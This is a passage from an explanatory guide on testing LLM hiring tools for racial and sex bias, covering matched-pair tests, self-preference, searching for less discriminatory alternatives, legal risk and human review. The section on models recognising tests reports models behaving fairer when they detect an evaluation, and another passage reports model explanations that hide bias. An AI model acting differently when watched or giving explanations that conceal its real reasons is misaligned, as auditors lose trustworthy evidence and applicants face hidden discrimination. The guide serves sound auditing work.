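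GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases don't seem to explain them.

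The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but none of its explanations mentioned either. A recruiter could not have noticed the problem by reading them, so an employer can't replace a matched test with a review of the explanations.

A candidate's college also affected the models' decisions. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges. This preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, although the colleges also differ in other ways.

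*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job advertisements with inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. The résumés all came from information technology, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. Still, the experiment is a strong argument for testing the full production prompt, including the job advertisement.

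This also limits the reassurance an employer can take from Vohra and Ravikiran's results. They tested newer models but used deliberately minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under simple conditions.

### Testing written summaries

A tool that writes summaries for recruiters produces no score to compare within a pair. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes. The first three sentences of a summary reported facts, and the fourth explained how the applicant suited the job.

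Changing the name barely changed the facts, but it sometimes changed the fourth sentence. For one applicant to a chief executive's job, a Llama model generated "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a black man's. Only the second phrase describes something the applicant has done rather than could do.

The researchers then had two of the four models grade each applicant's fit for the job out of ten. With a pass mark of six, changing the name changed the decision in 3% to 6% of comparisons when the model read the résumé, about 4% when it read the whole summary, and 9% to 10% when it read only the summary's fourth sentence. Those changes didn't consistently favour any group, so an audit of average scores would have missed them.

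Much of this seems to be instability rather than discrimination. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, running the same name again also produced an unusually large change. Losing a job because of a random choice of words is still unfair to the applicant. The employer can find many of these unstable cases by generating each summary twice, without knowing anyone's race or sex. However, the graders in this experiment were models, and recruiters who read the facts carefully might pay less attention to the phrasing.

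### Preference for the model's own writing

Matched tests can also reveal unfairness that isn't directly related to a protected trait. Many applicants now use a chatbot to improve their résumés, and the employer's tool may use the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots became common. They had language models write a new opening summary for each résumé based on the rest of its contents, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

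The larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measures of writing quality. Self-preference here is the percentage of the time a model chose its own version minus the percentage of the time it chose the human one. GPT-4o's self-preference of 82% therefore means that it chose its own version about 91% of the time.

Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge a sample of the summaries, to check whether the models had simply written better ones. The models still tended to choose their own version when the people preferred the human-written one. The evidence that a model prefers its own writing to another model's was much weaker, and it was not significant when the researchers used the human judgements. Applicants may therefore gain more from using any good chatbot than from guessing which one the employer uses.

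In a simulation with four interview places, applicants whose résumé summary was written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation, than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Real employers rarely compare two summaries of the same career, so the effect could be smaller when candidates differ in experience. An employer can check for this bias by having its model rewrite a sample of old résumés without adding facts, then comparing the model's scores for the two versions. If older or disabled applicants use chatbots less, a large difference in scores could also contribute to adverse impact.

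Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text it was evaluating reduced its self-preference only from 82% to 61%. A model's preference for its own writing can also distort test results. If a tester has the model under test write the sample résumés, it may give them all unusually high scores, leaving few borderline cases in which a name could make a difference.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests had been for. When the request was to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without any prompting. They also ranked the four applicants equal every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models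 were hiding a racial preference.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, confirm that leading models can often recognise evaluations, though the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers test for it. In an experiment about charitable donations, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that adding a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the models' bias. If hiring models react the same way, a test they can recognise as a test will make them look fairer than they are.

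Sending one application per request makes the test harder to recognize, because the two copies never appear together. The tester can also mix the test cases with ordinary applications and leave out any mention of an audit. Any warning against discrimination in the production prompt should stay, because real applicants will be scored with it. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their rankings by mixing candidates of different quality, and the models' output then identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. The researchers still found no significant racial gap, which is better evidence than the ties.

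### What a small gap means, and what a pass can miss

A gap of one percentage point may be trivial or serious, depending on how many people the tool passes. The impact ratio is 0.98 if the tool passes 50% of one group and 49% of the other, but 0.50 if it passes 2% and 1%. In the 2004 field experiment, the gap in callbacks was only 3.2 points, but employers called back so few people that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

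A high ratio doesn't settle the legal question either. In a group of 50,000 applicants, even one percentage point is 500 people. Each consistent flip means that an applicant's name decided the outcome, and US law forbids such a preference whichever group it favours. If a rejected applicant's expert gained access to the tool, they could run the applicant's file under other names.

A model can also pass the test perfectly and still produce adverse impact. Suppose changing "John" to "Joan" never changes its decision, but it selects 60% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20% of those with a career break. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women have had a break, it selects 56% of men and 44% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79. Something similar may have happened in the Eightfold data. The software had removed the names, yet each of the nine general-purpose models that Anzenberg and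 colleagues tested had a lowest racial impact ratio between 0.64 and 0.81.

The employer can look for the cause by changing one fact at a time, as a lender can when checking the reason for a refusal. Adding a career break to otherwise identical résumés would lower the pass rate by 40 points. But the tester has to guess which other details to try, such as college, postcode or job title, and there may be hundreds.

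### Testing each new version

In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.1 points to favouring black names by 0.6, and then to no significant gap. An employer that kept correcting for the first model's bias after switching to the second might have made the second one's bias worse. The small Llama model with the three-point gap was followed four months later by a larger one with almost no gap.

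An employer should also retest after changing the prompt, the job advertisement or the form of the answer, because these changes can matter as much as a new model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes writing dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and repeating the work after every update, as too slow and expensive for most software teams, and proposes having language models write the variants. An employer can also keep a private bank of résumés and names and reuse it after each change, which costs little once the bank is built.

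An employer should run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases. Two versions with the same average gap between groups may produce different results for many applicants, and a recruiter can read those applicants' files to judge which version made the better decisions.

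## Deciding whether to adopt the tool, and on what conditions

By this stage an employer may have a validation study, a bias audit and a matched-pair test, and their results may conflict. A tool can identify good candidates and score them the same whatever their names, yet pass one group at 75% of another's rate. The employer can adopt the tool, change it and test it again, give it a smaller role, or reject it.

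| Decision | Findings that point to it |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The tool finds qualified people at least as well as the present process, group differences stay within the employer's limit even after allowing for the margin of error, and changing a name rarely changes the result |
| Change and retest | The tool is useful, but a gap has a cause the employer can remove, such as a criterion the job doesn't need |
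| Give it a smaller role | The tool extracts facts reliably, but its scores don't predict who can do the job |
| Refuse | The scores predict nothing, names still affect decisions after several changes, or the vendor won't supply the data needed to find out |

A tool given a smaller role has to have less influence on decisions in practice. An employer might use the scores only to invite the strongest candidates to an early interview. If those interviews fill all the places, everyone else has lost the job because of the score, even if the employer points out that the tool rejects nobody.

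### When the result is inconclusive

Suppose a tool passes 30 of 60 applicants in group A and 28 of 60 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.93, but its margin of error runs from 0.64 to 1.35. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the margin would run from 0.83 to 1.05. An employer that won't accept a ratio below 0.80 can reasonably adopt the tool based on the larger sample, but the smaller sample isn't enough to decide.

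The employer can learn more by running the tool on live applications while recruiters make every decision without seeing the scores. This costs little, harms no applicant and shows where the tool and the recruiters disagree. The employer should set an end date and decide beforehand what to do if the results are still unclear by then, because an open-ended trial tends to turn into normal use.

A small employer may never have enough applicants to test the tool on. It can still run matched-pair tests, which don't need real applicants, and ask the vendor for results from similar jobs with the same settings. If doubts about the tool remain, the employer has to decide who should bear the remaining risk. Using a doubtful tool to sort files that a recruiter will read anyway would be easier to defend than using it to refuse people a benefit they depend on.

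### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If a useful tool produces a gap, the employer should look for a less discriminatory alternative. It can reuse the past applications that recruiters marked when it checked the tool's validity, and run them through several versions of the tool. It can vary the criteria, the wording of the prompt, the threshold or the model. The results for 2,000 applications might look like this:

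| Version | Share of qualified applicants passed | Files for recruiters to read | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 80% | 800 | 0.72 |
| No criterion on unbroken employment | 80% | 800 | 0.81 |
| No degree requirement | 76% | 800 | 0.79 |
| Different language model | 74% | 800 | 0.87 |
| No employment criterion, lower threshold | 90% | 1,200 | 0.88 |

The employer can plot the usefulness of these versions against their impact ratios, then discard any version if another with the same reading time is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Dropping the employment criterion raises the ratio without making the tool less useful, so the employer has no good reason to keep the current tool. That change is also better than dropping the degree requirement. The different model narrows the gap further but misses more qualified people.

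Lowering the threshold improves both measures, but recruiters have to read 400 more files, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. That may still be the best trade-off in the table, because it reduces wrongful rejections in every group.

An employer that tries many versions will also find some that look good by luck. If 20 prompts were equally fair and chance moved each measured ratio by about 0.06, independently of the others, the best-scoring one would look about 0.11 better than it really was. The employer should compare the versions on half of the applications and check the best-scoring one on the other half.

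*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, and that one of them will almost always have a smaller disparate impact. It proposes a legal duty to search reasonably for such a model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also concludes that accuracy and fairness don't always conflict.

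Both concern models that a developer trains for one task, and an employer that rents a language model can change less about it. But the Eightfold data suggest that the employer may still be able to reduce the gaps between groups by choosing a different model, without losing much accuracy, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate but had very different gaps.

### The monitoring of Upstart

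The fullest public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online lending platform. Its model, which is not a language model, uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for adverse impact and for alternatives that kept the model's predictive power.

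Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that black applicants' impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90, the threshold for searching for alternative models. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, then tried many combinations of variables and settings. It would not recommend a model that was meaningfully less accurate, that created or significantly worsened a serious gap for another group, or that predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Caro, Gillis and Nelson support the last condition in *Modernizing Fair Lending* (2024), arguing that the usual focus on equal approval rates and prices overlooks differences in predictive accuracy.

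Two of the alternatives show the choice Upstart faced:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Black applicants' impact ratio | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's original model was right about every borrower. The monitor found that this model overestimated defaults, so the real losses might have been smaller. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart repeat the search on the updated model.

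### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and improved its testing before each model update. But according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose.

A model's error varies from one sample of borrowers to another. For Upstart's model, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it put the model into use, so the monitor treated any alternative within 10 points as good enough, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

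Upstart measured the difference between the two models on the same borrowers. It argued that its business depends on lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. In a comment letter to bank regulators, Upstart (2021) had also argued that accuracy widens access to credit, because a better model finds reliable borrowers whom traditional scores miss.

Upstart seems to have the better statistical argument. If two models' errors rise and fall together and one is always five points worse, the difference is real, however much both vary. Oddly, the monitor's rule also allows a larger loss when the original model is less predictable.

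But a real difference can still be too small to matter, and the monitor had some good evidence that this one was. In a test with a simplified version of Upstart's model, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The researchers had used some of the later data to design the alternative, so the later loans weren't a fully independent test. Model 2 also predicted defaults about as well as the original, and was less accurate only when the measure included early repayment.

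The monitor warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, because its developers tuned the original model for accuracy. Upstart offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate it, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement to National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). That is probably true, but it doesn't show whether Upstart could have narrowed its own gap.

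An employer or lender can avoid much of this dispute by setting the acceptable loss of accuracy before it sees any alternatives. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders set the limit at the loss they already tolerate as a model ages, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure. This rule is sensible because a lender that tolerates a 5% drop in ordinary use can hardly reject a 3% drop that would narrow a racial gap. The CFPB's 2026 rule has since removed the effects test from the federal regulation on personal loans, but state law may still give lenders a reason to search for alternatives.

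### Redesigning a tool and altering its results

Organizations that look for a smaller racial gap in a tool's overall results are taking race into account, at least in the aggregate, and someone who loses out may sue over that. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out firefighters' exam results because the higher-scoring candidates were white.

Minority candidates had passed at about half the white candidates' rate, far below the four-fifths line, but the Court did not consider that gap enough to justify the city's action. According to Oyez (2008), an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the ruling found that the exams were job-related and that the city had no evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. To rely on the "strong basis in evidence" exception, an employer therefore needs both a low ratio and strong evidence either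 that the selection method isn't job-related and consistent with business necessity, or that the employer has refused to adopt an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Firefighters in Reverse Discrimination Case*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that reweighting the scores could also have been intentional discrimination.

Changing the tool carries much less legal risk before applicants have been scored than afterwards. Suppose an employer compares versions on old applications in March, drops the criterion on unbroken employment and opens the job in April. No applicant has a result to lose, and the same rule applies to everyone. If it instead scores April's applicants, sees that few black candidates have passed and runs everyone through a new prompt, some people who had passed will now fail because of the racial totals. This is close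 to what New Haven did. An employer that discovers a gap during use can usually change the tool for future vacancies with less risk, but it needs legal advice about the current one, because keeping the results may also expose it to a claim.

King and Wang (2024) similarly argue in a law journal article that employers may lawfully constrain how an algorithm analyses the data it learns from, but not the selections themselves. Courts haven't settled the point, and in its 2026 opinion the Justice Department objects to any pressure on employers to balance results by race. A redesign is easier to defend if it has a reason unrelated to race, such as that the job doesn't require unbroken employment. An employer would have a much weaker defence if it chose an odd rewording of the prompt only because it produced the best ratio.

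### Experiments with biased advice

Organisations often rely on human review to catch a tool's biased recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, tested whether this works with 528 people in the United States, across 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

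Participants first chose candidates without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral, some moderately favoured one group at rates based on the behaviour of real language models, and the most biased included only that group's candidates.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the bias. With the most biased advice on high-status jobs, they picked two people from the favoured group and one from the other about 90% of the time. This gives selection rates of 95% for the favoured group and 55% for the other, an impact ratio of 0.58. Copying the advice as far as the task allowed would have produced a ratio of 0.50, so human review reduced the bias only slightly. Some participants shifted towards the recommendations even though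 they considered them poor.

The participants were paid online volunteers rather than a sample of recruiters. The four candidates were also about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter who sees a clearly better candidate might resist the advice more. But the experiment did test the cases where a model's preference matters most, which are those where the candidates are close.

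A biased tool influenced professionals, though they did not simply obey it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and were paid according to how an applicant they had chosen performed. One tool favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

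Participants chose the tool's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that person two grades higher. Yet overall they favoured women when they had no tool and men when they used the discriminatory one. A second tool, which ignored sex and nationality, removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. A warning is therefore weak protection, and people who often disagree with a tool may still be influenced by it.

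The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. Recruiters there see a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or skip, and then search a CV database themselves. Relative to their numbers in the database, women appeared among the top suggestions at about 70% of men's rate. Recruiters who skipped the list contacted women at 81% of men's rate, and those who used it at 85%. The rate was 88% among candidates recruiters found through their own search after checking the list.

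Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the difference between 81% and 85% may reflect the kinds of job involved. A comparison within the same vacancies is stronger evidence. Women's rate was 71% of men's among the top suggestions and 79% among the people recruiters contacted from the list. These recruiters could look beyond the tool's suggestions and viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy, while the American participants had five résumés and four minutes. That may explain much of the difference in the studies' results, though the studies differ in many other ways.

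### Training and the order of work

Some of the American participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how readily people associate racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An employer shouldn't rely on such training to make a biased tool safe.

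It may be better to have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the model's. The evidence for this is indirect. In a reasoning task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave an answer and then saw an AI's. When the two differed, the least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show that answering first reduces reliance on the AI. Confident people can also be wrong. But if recruiters record a judgement first, the employer can also see what they would have decided without the tool.

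### What a real review needs

Reviewers can't reverse a rejection if they never see the file. Suppose a tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and recruiters then choose, without bias, half of those who passed in each group. The final selection rates are 25% and 17.5%, so the impact ratio is still 0.70. The review therefore has to include some rejected files.

Reviewers need enough time for each file. A recruiter with an hour for 60 files works at about the pace of the American experiment. Reviewers also need information other than the score, such as the original application, a work sample or an interview, because someone who reads only the model's summary has nothing to check it against. Finally, they need the authority to advance a low-scoring candidate without getting special permission or being penalized for working slowly. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul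 and colleagues' study put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a tool. Colorado's new rules treat largely the same conditions as evidence of independent review.

The employer should record every case where a reviewer disagrees with the tool, with the reason and the final decision. If reviewers override only 2% of recommendations, the tool could be excellent, or the reviewers may not be paying attention. To tell which, the employer can put 50 deliberately wrong recommendations among the test files and count how many the reviewers catch. It should also compare overrides by group, because reviewers may have their own biases.

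### Conditions for use

If it adopts the tool, the employer should log the extracted text, prompt, model version, score, threshold and human decision for each application. Without the extracted text, nobody can later tell whether the model misjudged a job or the parser deleted it.

Applicants need notice that the employer uses the tool and a simple way to appeal, ideally to someone who hasn't seen the score. Appeals can also show how often rejections are wrong. If reviewers reverse 30 of 100 appealed rejections, the employer should check a sample of the rejected applicants who didn't appeal. The rate may differ for them, since people who appeal may not be typical.

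The contract should name a fixed model version and require the vendor to give notice before changing it and to keep both versions available for a testing period. In 2020 the CFPB set similar conditions for Upstart, which had to report significant model changes before making them, test regularly for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and research less discriminatory alternatives. The notice should also cover changes made by the vendor's suppliers. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring tools as chains of components through which bias can spread, and warns that training data written by language models can make the source of bias harder to trace.

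The employer should monitor selection rates separately for each job, but this detects changes slowly. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job every month, and an update lowers group B's pass rate from 50% to 40%. The employer would need about four months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and by then the tool would have rejected about 40 more people from group B than it would have without the update. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If the employer tests monthly at the usual 5% significance level, a job with no real gap has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year, so a single alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown.

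Rerunning the same 500 stored applications every week reveals changes in the tool much faster than the live figures do. If the scores move by more than their normal variation, something in the tool has changed. The check costs at most about $10 at the prices Anzenberg and colleagues reported. It can't detect a change in who applies, so the employer still needs the live figures.

### Events that end an audit's validity

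An audit describes one configuration and one group of applicants. Some changes should trigger a new test before the employer relies on the tool again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or parser | Validation, matched pairs and group comparison, with old and new versions on the same files |
| New prompt, criteria or job advertisement | Matched pairs and group comparison |
| New threshold | Selection rates and wrongful rejections at the new cutoff, from the existing scores |
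| New role | Validation and group comparison for that role |
| Different applicant pool | Group comparison on recent applicants, and validation if their experience differs |

The last of these is easy to miss because the tool itself hasn't changed. At Jobindex, women's share of the top suggestions, relative to their numbers in the database, rose slowly over 27 months even though the company never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this happened because the mix of CVs changed. They also found large differences between occupations, so a good result for one occupation is weak evidence about another.

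A yearly audit can't keep up with such changes. An employer that completes its audit in January and receives a new model in February can use the new model for eleven months, though the audit tested only the old one. The next audit may also miss a later change if it pools the year's data. Suppose the tool passes half of each group for ten months, then an update cuts group B's pass rate to 30% for the last two. If applications arrive evenly, group B's rate for the year is 46.7% and its impact ratio is 0.93. An auditor who splits the data at the date of the update will find a current ratio of 0.60.
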